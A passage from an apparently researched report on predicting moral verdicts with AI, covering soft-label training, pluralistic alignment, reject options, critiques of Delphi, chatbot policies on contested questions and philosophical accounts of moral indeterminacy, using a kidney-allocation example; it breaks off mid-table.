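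The Dirichlet output also turned out not to be necessary for that score. A simpler way to use all the votes is to train an ordinary softmax model on soft labels, which are the observed shares themselves. Lourie and colleagues compared the options on the development set, where the best possible score was 0.735:

| What RoBERTa trained on | Cross-entropy |
| --- | --- |
| Majority label only | 1.043 |
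| Each vote as a separate example | 1.045 |
| Soft labels | 1.027 |
| Vote counts, with the Dirichlet output | 1.027 |

Lourie and colleagues suggest that treating each vote as a separate training example did poorly because some anecdotes have thousands more votes than others and dominate training. Soft labels and the Dirichlet output tied, and each closed only about a twentieth of the gap between majority-label training and the best possible score.

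Cross-entropy here depends only on the expected shares, which a softmax can represent as well as a Dirichlet output can. The Dirichlet output also has a width, but this test doesn't score whether the width is correct, so the tie doesn't show that the Dirichlet output is useless.

Soft labels also performed well in later work. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, trained several models to label the moral values expressed in tweets, Reddit posts and arguments, which is a different task from judging who is in the wrong. RoBERTa with soft labels was the best overall at matching the spread of the annotators' labels, although other methods beat it on some measures. On the Reddit posts, however, it predicted disagreement on items that annotators agreed about. A developer who trains on splits should check that the model still predicts agreement when people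 agree.

*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) uses similar data to infer one hidden true label for each text instead of reporting the disagreement. It estimates how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake and weighs the labels accordingly. Much like the jury theorem, it makes the weak assumption that annotators are right more often than not. On a 53–47 kidney vote, the jury calculation put patient A's chance of being the right choice as high as 92%, while a verdict distribution gives 53%. Both numbers can be correct, because the first treats the votes as evidence of which choice is right and the second describes the votes themselves. A developer who reports either number should say which it is.

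### Three ways to represent people who disagree

Chat models can represent a split in more ways than a classifier can. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three aims for a model that serves people with different values. The kidney case shows how far apart they are:

| Aim | Response to the divided kidney case | What one user misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
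| Distributional pluralism: match a population's answers | "Patient A" in about 53 of 100 separate conversations, "patient B" in the other 47 | That anybody disagrees |
| Overton pluralism: present every reasonable answer | One reply that explains why some people would choose patient A and others patient B | How many people hold each view |
| Steerable pluralism: answer from a chosen viewpoint | "Patient B" if the user asks for a view that puts years of life first, "patient A" if the user asks for one that puts waiting time first | The other viewpoints |

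Sorensen and colleagues call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer about as often as people do. This differs from reporting the distribution, because a user who asks once gets one verdict and no sign of the split. Across many users, the model works like a lottery weighted by public opinion. This would partly answer the complaint that the minority never gets its way, since across a hundred similar pairs patient B would get the kidney about 47 times. But the model would also reproduce whatever else is in the data, including mistakes. In the near-unanimous case, it would recommend patient B about eight times in a thousand, even if the 0.8% who chose B had clicked the wrong button. Sorensen and colleagues also worry that such a model would repeat harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are, and they suggest filtering out unreasonable answers first. They see its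 main use as simulating populations, for example to pilot a survey.

**Overton pluralism** is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it or "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They count an answer as correct if it can be conclusively verified or an overwhelming majority agrees with it. By this standard, the near-unanimous case has one correct answer, and a model should simply give it. The divided case has at least two reasonable answers. Flipping a coin is possibly a third, since participants in McElfresh and colleagues' survey chose it about 30% of the time when they had that option.

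It is hard to decide how large a significant swath is. If the threshold is too low, a fringe view will appear beside a common one as if the two had equal support. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support for each answer, which would combine the reasons with the verdict distribution. I think this combination is the most useful output for a reader, though the same researchers warned in 2024 that language models were poor at expressing such support accurately.

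*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that ordinary training may already produce some Overton pluralism, because long answers tend to mention a few perspectives. Other researchers train for it directly. Modular Pluralism, an earlier system, combined a main model with several models of particular communities and needed another model to summarize their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes one small model trained to give the range of views by itself.

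**Steerable pluralism** suits a user who already has a moral outlook and wants to know what follows from it. The Bradley–Terry models that Boerstler and colleagues fitted to each participant are similar, since each is based on one person's priorities. Sorensen and colleagues observe that choosing a moral framework may leave only one faithful answer, while choosing a population may leave several. For example, "Answer as someone who gives the kidney to whoever gains the most years" yields patient B, but "Answer as a nurse" leaves the question open because nurses disagree too.

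Predicting how a group's answers are spread can also produce stereotypes. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked models to predict how likely Democrats were to read various books. The models predicted that 25% of Democrats would answer "very likely", but only 12% did. Showing the models five real survey results from the same group greatly reduced the error.

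### Getting a distribution out of a chat model

A classifier outputs a share for each verdict, but a chat model produces text, so a developer has to choose how to extract a distribution from it.

The most direct way to measure how a model's verdicts are spread is to ask it the same question many times and count the answers. Dickerson and colleagues put 14 kidney choices to each of their models 60 times. They used the default temperature of 1 (temperature controls how random the output is) and kept the earlier questions and answers in the chat, since a human participant would remember them. Sixty answers are enough to notice that a model always gives the same answer, but too few to measure a close split, because the standard error is about 6 percentage points. Estimating the split to within 2 points with 95% confidence would take about 2,400 answers to each question.

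Another option is to read the model's token probabilities. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt requires a one-letter answer, the probabilities of "A" and "B" provide a distribution from a single query. This is fast and has no sampling error. It works less well with a model that reasons before answering, because the probabilities then depend on the conclusion of that particular chain of reasoning.

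The developer can also ask the model for percentages, with a question like "What share of people would choose patient A?" The model then predicts other people's answers, which is what a moral verdict predictor is supposed to do. Repeatedly sampling answers to "Who should get the kidney?" measures how much the model's own answers vary. A model could answer "patient A" every time and still correctly estimate that 53% of people would choose patient A.

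Meister and colleagues compared methods of this kind. When they asked models to simulate a coin and told them the exact probability of heads, the token probabilities for heads and tails were still badly wrong. Stated percentages were much closer, as were runs in which the model wrote out 30 flips in a row. Token probabilities were also the least accurate on real surveys. For GPT-4, the average total variation distance from the human answers (on a two-option question, the gap between the predicted and actual share for either option) was 0.23 for stated percentages, 0.28 for a string of 30 answers and 0.55 for token probabilities. Giving every option an equal share scored 0.36, better than the raw token probabilities. Rescaling the token probabilities reduced GPT-4's distance to 0.27 but hardly helped Llama 3.

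These models are now old, but the lesson about measurement probably still applies: a poor result may come from the extraction method and not from what the model has learned about people. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) adopted stated percentages for this reason. (How closely current models match human splits on moral cases is the subject of a later section.)

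However, stated percentages bring back the problem of the ambiguous 0.5. A chat model that answers "about 50%" may be predicting a split or just hedging. A developer could also ask for a range, but would need to check the ranges against real surveys, just as with the percentages.

### Whose verdicts?

Every verdict distribution describes some population, and somebody has to choose which one. Sorensen and colleagues ask which population a general product like ChatGPT should target, and they don't claim to have an answer. Lourie and colleagues, whose own data come from Reddit users who choose to judge strangers, warn that one community's norms may be wrong for another.

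The 52.9% figure has the same limitation. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 82 people for that study through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. If we count people rather than their many repeated answers as the sample, the margin of error is roughly 8 or 9 points either way, so patient B might be the more popular choice even among people like these. The sample was also not designed to represent those with the most at stake. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), which collected public judgments about kidney patients and built them into a matching algorithm, does not advocate using its weights in a real exchange. It recommends first getting input from patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff.

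But even a survey of everyone doesn't settle how much weight each group should get. Suppose 70% of patients would choose patient A and only 35% of surgeons would. If patients make up nine tenths of the people surveyed and each person counts equally, the share for A is 66.5%. If the two groups count equally, it is 52.5%.

The best reply is that a point prediction such as "Patient A" also depends on whose verdicts are counted and how they are weighted, but hides that choice. A distribution at least prompts readers to ask "53% of whom?", and the developer can answer by naming the population, giving the sample size and reporting groups separately where they differ. This is a convincing reason to prefer a distribution to a point prediction, but it doesn't help a developer who has no good data on the relevant population. In that case, the honest output would be a wide range.

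### A poll is not moral advice

Someone who asks who *ought* to get the kidney could fairly object that "52.9% of answers favored patient A" doesn't answer the question. If the public has a bad reason for its preference, measuring the preference precisely doesn't make it any better. Boerstler and colleagues cite a similar objection from Rogowski and John (2024), who argue that the usual ways of combining people's preferences about health care may not lead to equitable or socially valuable outcomes.

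This objection is correct, but it counts against any use of verdict data for moral guidance, so it applies at least as strongly to "patient A should get the kidney". The distribution at least isn't worded as advice. Dickerson and colleagues add the political argument that a system that always returns the same option makes that option look authoritative and leaves people who disagree with less to contest it with. A patient who loses out on a kidney could point to a published 47.1% as evidence that a reasonable person might have decided otherwise. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether users read the numbers this way or treat the larger one as the answer.

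A decision rule can also use a distribution, but someone has to choose the rule. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas that combine the satisfaction of each member of a "jury" into one score. The formulas range from taking the average satisfaction to taking that of the least satisfied member. Suppose a juror's satisfaction is 1 if their preferred patient gets the kidney and 0 otherwise. The average is then 0.529 for patient A and 0.471 for patient B, so averaging selects patient A. The least satisfied juror scores 0 whichever patient is chosen, so the least-satisfied rule produces a tie. The same distribution therefore supports giving the kidney to patient A or tossing a coin, and choosing between these is a moral question that the distribution doesn't settle.

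## The case for giving no verdict on divided cases

When 52.9% of answers favor one patient and 47.1% favor the other, a predictor can decline to give a verdict and pass the case to a person. Machine learning researchers worked out decades ago when declining is better than answering. Some critics argue that models shouldn't give moral verdicts at all, even when nearly everybody agrees.

### When abstaining costs less than answering

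A model with a reject option can return "no answer" as well as the usual labels. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs d. If the leading verdict has probability p, giving it costs 1 − p on average. Answering is then at least as cheap as abstaining when

1 − p ≤ d, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − d

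Under Chow's rule, if the developer considers ten abstentions as bad as three wrong answers (d = 0.3), the model should answer only if the leading verdict has a probability of at least 0.7.

| | Divided kidney case | Near-unanimous kidney case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of "patient A" | 0.529 | 0.992 |
| Expected cost of answering "patient A" | 0.471 | 0.008 |
| Cost of abstaining | 0.3 | 0.3 |
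| Cheaper choice | Abstain | Answer |

Over 100 cases, half of each type, the total penalty would be about 24 for always answering, 30 for always abstaining, and about 15 for following the rule.

With only two verdicts, the leading one always has a probability of at least one half. If a developer sets d at 0.5 or higher, the model therefore never needs to abstain, however evenly people are split.

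The rule doesn't require a precise probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, a developer only needs to know that a label's probability is above 0.8, because the choice is the same at 0.88 and at 0.96. In the divided kidney case, the survey's margin of error means the true share for patient A could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 62%. Either patient could be ahead, but the whole range falls between 30% and 70%, where the model should abstain. A developer can be fairly sure that a case is divided long before knowing which side is larger.

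So far, an "error" has meant a mismatch with the verdict of one person picked at random, but other definitions change the result. If an error means disagreeing with the majority, the model should answer at d = 0.3, because a sample of 82 people gives a roughly 75% probability that patient A is the more popular choice. A large enough survey would leave almost no doubt about the majority, and so no reason to abstain. If an error means choosing the patient who ought *not* to get the kidney, its probability depends on how reliable people's moral judgments are, which can't be determined from the verdicts. Using Chow's rule to justify abstaining on divided cases therefore assumes that a large minority counts against an answer.

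### Too little data, or people who disagree

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. Novelty rejection is for a case too unlike the training data. For example, a model trained on the five features in the kidney study would have no good basis for predicting how people would judge a case in which a patient had once donated a kidney to a stranger. Ambiguity rejection is for a case where the model can't predict the correct label from the information it has, even if its training data included many similar cases.

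More data usually helps with novelty but often doesn't help with ambiguity. If a population divides 53 to 47, asking another 10,000 people will only measure the split more precisely. Hendrickx and colleagues add that a model can be too simple for the pattern it has to learn. A basic Bradley–Terry model can't represent the cut-offs that some people use, so it might predict a near-even split on a case where people agree. Correcting this error would require a different model.

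Chow's rule uses only the probability of the leading verdict, so it can't tell a known split from missing evidence. The two need different responses:

| | People mostly agree | People divide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model has good evidence of how people judge | Give the verdict and the share of people who hold it | Report the split and refer any decision to a responsible person |
| The model has little evidence of how people judge | Say that data are missing, survey people, then give the verdict | Say that data are missing, survey people, then report the split |

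Without good evidence, nobody can tell from the model's output which column applies, so the first step is the same in both. A bare "no verdict" is a poor output because the person who receives it doesn't know whether to commission a survey or start deliberating. A developer can fix this by including the reason for withholding a verdict.

The design of the reject option also limits which cases it catches. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that checks a case before the predictor sees it. Such a filter typically measures only how much the case resembles the training data, so it would stop the former donor but let the 53–47 case through. A second design uses the predictor's own confidence and can catch divided cases, but only if the confidence score is reliable. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi called practicing drums at 12:15 pm "okay" and at 12:30 pm "rude", and that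 it judged "performing genocide" to be "okay" if it creates jobs. A confidence-based reject option would have blocked the genocide verdict only if Delphi had given it a low probability.

### The argument against any moral verdict from a model

Soon after Delphi's release, Talat, Blix and colleagues responded with *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They broadened the argument in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), which calls any model that generates moral verdicts "unsafe at any accuracy". If they are right, a predictor should also abstain on the near-unanimous kidney case.

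Talat and colleagues' critique includes an audit of Delphi's training data and outputs. They found that the Reddit forum behind *SCRUPLES* supplied all or much of the material for three of the five source datasets. They also found judgments that aren't about morality. Delphi answered "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but not unethical. It answered "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee both if you're Mormon and if you're pregnant, although the first concerns a religious rule and the second concerns health. The short descriptions of situations also leave out context, and Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper.

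Talat and colleagues note that "should I do my homework?" can be a question about what you want, what would serve your goals or what the rules require. Two people who answer it differently may not disagree about anything, so some splits in moral judgment data could come from ambiguous wording. Clearer questions and more careful labels would fix much of this.

Talat and colleagues' main objection would remain even with perfect data. A moral judgment is a claim about how things ought to be, so in their view a model that generates moral judgments is prescribing, whatever its developers intended. If the model learned from an average of people's verdicts, it also treats the common view as the correct one. They argue that averaging works for guessing the weight of an ox but not for moral questions, on which majorities have been badly wrong. They point to anti-Roma discrimination, which most people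 support in some parts of Europe today, and to the past acceptance of slavery. People changed such norms by disagreeing with them. Talat and colleagues call a model that turns existing judgments into norms "populism without democracy" because it appeals to the majority but gives nobody a way to take part or object.

This is a strong objection to treating the most common verdict as right, and it can stand even if moral questions have right answers. Talat and colleagues themselves call anti-Roma discrimination unethical even where most people support it, which suggests that some moral views are better than others and that choosing the most common view is a bad way to find them.

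Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is descriptive. They distinguish describing a belief ("people think abandoning babies is bad") from telling people how to behave ("abandoning babies is bad"). Showing that people should follow the dominant opinions would take further arguments, which they do not offer.

They also answer the objection that a model trained on conflicting judgments must contradict itself. Moral philosophers regularly start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles, so starting from conflicting judgments isn't a fatal flaw. They concede that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts the way philosophers do.

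The second reply is convincing, but the first has a problem, because Delphi's output is worded like the prescriptive sentence in their own example. According to the Carnegie Council, visitors to the public website coaxed racist, sexist and pro-genocide verdicts out of Delphi, after which the site added a disclaimer, within days of its launch, and soon afterwards terms with three boxes to tick.

Talat and colleagues accept that a representative set of judgments might be useful for purely descriptive work on a population's ethical views, as long as researchers justify the method against surveys, experiments and other established tools. A predictor could meet this standard by reporting how verdicts are distributed in a named population, but not by stating that "patient A should get the kidney".

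### Passing the case to someone who answers for it

In their 2022 critique, Talat and colleagues also argue that it is unclear who should defend a model's verdicts. A crowdworker can, at least in principle, answer for their own judgment of a case, but a trained model recombines many workers' judgments into new verdicts that none of them made or even knows about. Talat and colleagues add that European Union data protection law gives people a right to challenge some automated decisions, and that users would struggle to do so on principled grounds if the moral prediction were deep inside a larger system.

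Jiang and colleagues largely agree, writing that humans should decide whether, when and how to apply a model's moral sense in automated decisions.

This argument is strongest for divided cases. If the hospital rejects the patient whom only 0.8% of answers favored, few people will think it chose wrongly. But nearly half of the answers favored patient B in the divided case, so if the hospital rejects B, B can reasonably expect an explanation. A transplant committee can give its reasons and hear from B's doctor, and the hospital can replace committee members who decide badly. Hendrickx and colleagues say that a reject option still saves time if people have to handle only a few cases, but organ allocation could have many divided cases.

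Referring a case to a human won't necessarily make the decision less arbitrary. If one doctor decides and the doctor's views are like the public's, patient A has about a 53% chance of being chosen, and another doctor might choose differently the next day. Referral adds a person who has to justify the choice, which is worth something only if that person considers the case instead of just signing off on a default.

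### What AI companies ask of their chatbots

General chatbots also get moral questions, and their developers have written policies for them. Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 to set out how its Claude models should behave, and calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude. According to an analysis on the legal website Lawfare, the constitution prescribes "professional reticence" on contested political and social questions, meaning that Claude should present balanced perspectives and not advocate one.

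The constitution also asks Claude to aim for "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions", and it compares ethics to unsolved problems in mathematics. Rick Mossart quotes these passages in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'* and objects that such an influential system needs firmer guidance. The objection has some force, since a developer couldn't derive a threshold like 0.7 from this wording. But a fixed threshold would be hard to apply, because most questions people ask a chatbot come without survey data.

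OpenAI calls its Model Spec a formal framework for model behavior in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The February 2025 version, since revised, included the headings "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Another heading ruled out treating topics as off limits, apart from specific restrictions.

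Both companies therefore ask for partial abstention, in which the chatbot discusses a contested question without giving its own verdict. This is close to Overton pluralism and more useful than a flat refusal.

A written policy doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the then-current version of Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's specification 79% of the time. OpenAI's models did better on statements about avoiding judgmental refusals and presenting varied political opinions. Both companies have since replaced these models and revised their documents, so the scores are weak evidence about current chatbots.

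### Do models abstain when they should?

There is little direct evidence about abstention in moral cases. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate language models' ethical competence, and they warn that existing tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgments on curated scenarios. Such tests are of little use for studying abstention, particularly if the curators removed the divided cases, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for the main part of ETHICS.

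Plain accuracy also discourages abstention. A test that gives one point for a match and none for anything else scores "no verdict" the same as a wrong answer. In Chow's terms, this sets d at 1, so the model should always answer, even when it is guessing. Developers who train or select models by such scores shouldn't expect them to abstain.

The results so far aren't encouraging. The early models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested were not much better than chance at telling divided scenarios from clear ones, though current models may do far better. More recently, Dickerson and colleagues found that language models rarely chose to flip a coin between kidney patients when given the option, although declining to favor either patient is only one way to abstain.

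A better test would use an error–reject curve, which plots a model's error rate on the cases it answers against the share of cases it declines. Suppose a test has 100 kidney cases, half like the divided one and half like the near-unanimous one, and each answer is compared with one random person's verdict. A model that answers everything is wrong about 24% of the time. If it declines exactly the divided half, its error rate on the rest falls to 0.8%. If it declines half of the cases at random, the rate stays at about 24%. The number of refusals is the same in both cases, but the curve shows whether the model abstains on the right ones. To draw the curve, researchers need test sets that include divided cases and record how people split on them.

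### When nothing is decided, something still happens

Abstaining may not be neutral, because its effect depends on what happens next. If the hospital's default is to give the kidney to whoever has waited longest, abstaining sends it to patient A unless someone intervenes. If the default is to maximize years of life gained, abstaining sends it to patient B. If nobody decides in time, the kidney may go to waste. A hate speech filter that abstains leaves the post online unless a moderator steps in.

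*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the penalty for abstaining varies from case to case. If a committee can meet tomorrow, the penalty might be 0.1, and the model should abstain on a divided case. If a donor kidney will be unusable in an hour and no doctor is available, the penalty might be 0.6, and the model should answer even though people are almost evenly split. The argument for abstaining therefore depends on someone being ready to take over.

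People may want help most on divided cases. Hardly anyone needs advice on the near-unanimous kidney case, but a doctor facing the divided one might welcome some. A model that gives no verdict withholds some of that help, but it can still give other advice. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which only about 0.01% of US conversations asked Claude whom or what to vote for. People more often asked questions that could help them make up their own minds, such as where candidates stand on an issue. Voting differs from a moral dilemma, and some users may not ask because they expect Claude to decline, but this is still some evidence that a model can be useful on contested questions without taking a side.

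The hardest problem is deciding which questions count as divided. Lawfare's analysis describes the reticence in Anthropic's constitution as a form of political liberalism, a view associated with John Rawls that looks for principles people with different worldviews can share. People who reject that view could object to the reticence, so declining to take sides isn't neutral.

Numbers don't remove the problem, because somebody has to choose the threshold and the population, and the choice of population can decide whether a case counts as divided. Suppose again that 70% of patients and 35% of surgeons would choose patient A in the kidney case. At d = 0.3, a model that predicts patients' verdicts has just enough agreement to answer "patient A". A model that predicts surgeons' verdicts should abstain, since only 65% of them favor patient B.

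A fixed threshold also doesn't filter out prejudices that most people share. If 90% of a population approved of refusing to rent homes to Roma families, a model trained on that population's verdicts would have confidence well above the 0.7 threshold and would answer that the refusal is acceptable. Chow's rule withholds a verdict only when the dissenting minority is large, so it would not protect the people Talat and colleagues worry about most. To withhold the verdict in the rental case, the developer would have to judge that the majority is wrong.

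## The case for saying that a question has no determinate answer

A predictor that abstains leaves open whether the question has a right answer. An indeterminacy flag is a stronger output because it means that nothing makes either verdict correct, so neither a bigger survey nor a wiser committee would find a right answer. A word whose ordinary uses differ helps show how a moral question could be like that.

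A patient who can no longer breathe unaided asks a doctor to switch off the ventilator. The doctor does so, and the patient dies. Did the doctor kill the patient or let the patient die? In a typical killing, somebody does something, the victim would otherwise have lived longer, and that act, not an illness, causes the death. Here the doctor does something, and the patient would otherwise have lived longer, but the illness stops the breathing. A doctor who never connected the ventilator would have let the patient die. An heir who switched it off to inherit sooner would have killed the patient. You could know everything about the patient's lungs and the doctor's motives and still not know which description fits.

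If killing a patient is always wrong and letting one die sometimes isn't, doubt about whether the doctor's act counts as killing becomes doubt about whether it was wrong. But Williams points out that a moral theory can prevent this, for instance with a rule that a prohibition lapses in borderline cases. One could also hold that the patient's request makes the act permissible whether or not it counts as killing. "Was it wrong?" may therefore have a determinate answer even when "Was it killing?" does not, so a predictor that flags a question as indeterminate has to specify which question it is flagging.

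### Where indeterminacy gets into morality

Williams surveys the ways in which moral questions can become indeterminate. Vague words in moral rules are the most obvious:

| Source | Example | What is unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A vague word in a moral rule | "Do not kill innocent people" | What counts as killing, and who counts as a person |
| A vague word in a promise | Someone promises the family not to work at weekends | Whether answering one email on a Sunday is work |
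| Personal identity | Severe psychological disruption changes someone over the years | Whether suffering before and after it falls on one person, which matters if it is unjust to concentrate suffering on one person |
| Weighing unlike considerations | You promised to vote for Mary, but Fred's policies are better | How much better Fred's policies must be to release you |

The promise row matters because promises can make a moral question vague even if the moral code is perfectly precise. People can promise almost anything, in any words they like.

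Anyone who denies that moral questions can be indeterminate must also explain away cases built from a series of small steps. Taking one drop of blood from someone is harmless and taking all of it is murder, yet no single drop seems to turn a permissible act into a wrong one. Williams thinks such cases are a good reply to people who deny moral indeterminacy altogether, although they don't show where it comes from. Those people could respond with a moral theory that has no vague terms. The best candidate he can think of is a form of utilitarianism on which only the total amount of pleasure counts, and he doubts that amounts of pleasure are always exact.

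Vague words cause little indeterminacy in the kidney survey, because participants saw exact numbers of dependents and years. A real hospital would have to decide whether an aunt who needs a weekly visit is a dependent. Any indeterminacy that remains in the survey comes from how to weigh dependents against years. Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* raises a similar doubt about whether there is an objective answer to whether scarce health resources should go to the worst off or to those who would benefit most.

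### Loose meanings, hidden facts or an unsettled world

The most familiar explanation for indeterminacy is that our words are too vague to settle every case. Under supervaluation, which the philosopher Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, a claim is determinately true if it is true on every admissible way of making its vague words precise, determinately false if it is false on all of them, and indeterminate otherwise. A way of making a word precise is admissible if it gets the clear cases right.

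Killing can be defined widely or narrowly. On the wide definition, you kill someone if they would have lived longer without your act. The narrow definition is the same, except that ending a treatment you have the authority to end doesn't count. The heir kills on both definitions, so it is determinately true that the heir killed. The doctor who never connected the machine kills on neither. The doctor who switched it off at the patient's request kills only on the wide definition, so it is indeterminate whether that doctor killed. A third definition, "starting the process that causes the death", would be inadmissible because it would imply that the heir did not kill.

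The same test works on weights. Let one year of life gained be the unit, and ignore working hours and body weight. In the divided kidney case, patient B is ahead by 10 years of life. Patient A has one more dependent, worth D, and two more years of waiting, worth W each, so A comes first when

D + 2W > 10

Suppose that any value of D from 3 to 12 and any value of W from 1 to 3 is admissible (the ranges are invented). With the lowest values, A's side adds up to 5 and patient B comes first. With the highest, it adds up to 18 and patient A comes first, so neither patient is determinately the better candidate. In the near-unanimous case, patient A leads by 15 years of life, two dependents and two years of waiting, which together are worth at least 23 years of life. Patient B's only advantage is ten more working hours a week, so A comes first on every weighting that values those hours at less than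 23 years of life.

Epistemicists think these questions do have determinate answers. In Timothy Williamson's version, which Williams discusses, there is an exact drop at which taking blood becomes wrong, but nobody can know which one it is. Williamson explains that the boundary of a word depends on how a whole community uses it, and slightly different usage somewhere else would have moved it. Someone who guesses that patch 545 is the last blue one in a long row may be right, but could so easily have been wrong that the guess isn't knowledge. If epistemicism is true, an indeterminacy flag is always false, and the correct output would be "nobody can know".

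Williams objects to Williamson's explanation on grounds specific to morality. The objection uses Moral Twin Earth, a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons. On Earth, people's use of "permissible" follows the consequences of actions. On Twin Earth, it follows Kant's categorical imperative. In both places the word guides action, praise and blame. A visitor from Earth would think that the locals were mistaken about what is permissible, not that their word meant something else. So the meaning of "permissible" seems to stay fixed even when usage changes a great deal, whereas Williamson's explanation requires it to shift when usage changes slightly. A word's meaning could in principle stay fixed through large changes in usage and still shift a little with small ones. Williams doubts this, because the intuition is just as strong if the two communities differ only over borderline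 cases.

The third account puts the indeterminacy in the world. In a theory that Williams developed with Elizabeth Barnes, indeterminacy is a basic feature of reality. For example, if nothing yet settles whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow, then it is indeterminate whether they will. This account fits better with the view that moral words keep their meaning, because the indeterminacy doesn't depend on how people talk. Williams finds it more promising than epistemicism for anyone who wants to treat indeterminacy like ordinary uncertainty. But it requires accepting that some moral facts are unsettled, with no deeper explanation of why.

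### When neither patient is better

The kidney case might be hard for a different reason. People sometimes judge that neither of two options is better and still don't think them equal. The usual argument that two options can be related this way is the small-improvement argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out in general form. Imagine a patient A+ who is exactly like patient A except that A+ would gain 10 years and one month of life.

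1. Neither patient A nor patient B is a better candidate than the other.
2. A+ is a better candidate than A.
3. A+ is not a better candidate than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good candidates, because anyone better than A would then also be better than B.

When two patients have identical profiles, an extra month for one of them breaks the tie. If an extra month for A or B does not decide between them, then A and B were not tied.

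The first and third premises are judgments that a reader may not share. Someone who cares mostly about years of life will think B is simply better. The survey by Boerstler and colleagues can't settle this disagreement, because participants had to choose a patient and never saw a difference as small as a month. The possible values for life gained were 0, 5, 10, 20 and 25 years.

If the premises hold, one conclusion is that the patients are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation holds between them. Ruth Chang instead argues that they can be "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. Her chaining argument, which she illustrates with Mozart and Michelangelo, can be applied here to a line of patients like A, each gaining one month less than the one before, down to one who would gain nothing. Patient B is clearly a better candidate than the last patient in the line,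 so those two are comparable. Chang's principle is that a small difference in a single respect can't make comparable things incomparable. Each patient in the line differs from the next by only one month, so B must be comparable with A as well.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that "comparable with" is vague and that the argument relies on this vagueness. This is a serious problem, because the argument has the same form as the reasoning that one drop of blood never matters.

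On a simpler reading, the small-improvement argument shows that the comparison is vague. Nicolas Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument can't be used to distinguish incomparability from vagueness in words like "better than". The invented weights support this. An extra month lowers the threshold for ranking patient A first from 10 to about 9.9. Some admissible weightings still put A+ first and some still put B first, so the small improvement doesn't settle the ranking, as the third premise requires. John Broome makes the stronger claim that vagueness rules out any other kind of incommensurability, but the principle he relied on faces several counterexamples, and *Incommensurability and Vagueness* presents a model that allows for both kinds.

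The dispute affects how a flag should be worded. If the comparison is vague, "there is no determinate answer" is right. If the patients are on a par, the question of which is the better candidate does have a determinate answer, which is that neither is better and they aren't equal. "Neither patient is determinately the better candidate" is correct on both views, so a developer who doesn't want to take sides could use that wording.

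But the choice of label has consequences, according to Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*. She holds that with uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, the way the options relate always permits you to pick arbitrarily, and that when they are on a par it never does. If she is right and the kidney patients are on a par, the people who chose the coin in McElfresh and colleagues' survey made a mistake. (What someone should do once a case is flagged belongs to a later section.)

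### What this means for the design of AI systems

Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices and hand them to people. In a 2025 talk at Oxford, Chang said AI designers wrongly assume that one of two options must be better or the two must be equal (Cheng, *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*). In an interview with Cherwell, she concedes that correcting this assumption will be expensive (*Ruth Chang*, 2026). She now leads a publicly funded research project on it (Oxford Faculty of Law, *The Parity Model*).

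Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, traces the assumption to the way many systems combine several goals into one score by giving each goal a weight. Of any two scores, either one is higher or they are equal. The Bradley–Terry models of kidney choices work this way. Pareto optimisation instead discards only those options that another option beats on one goal without losing on any other. It would keep both patients in the divided case. But it would also keep both a patient who would gain one month and has an elderly dependent and one who would gain 25 years and has none. Few people would find that choice hard, so keeping both options doesn't show that the choice between them is hard.

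Wang's criticism applies less directly to chatbots, because a chatbot told about the two patients can reply that the choice is hard without weighing any goals. Wang thinks a model could in theory learn to predict which options people find incommensurable, but doubts that researchers could collect good enough data, because few respondents reliably distinguish "neither is better" from "they are equal" and "I'm not sure".

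Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, carry the accounts of vagueness over to AI development more broadly. They argue that developers and their critics have taken up the three accounts without reflecting on them, and that each leads to a preferred kind of feedback:

| Account of vagueness | Standard it leads to | Preferred feedback | Applied to the kidney case |
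| --- | --- | --- | --- |
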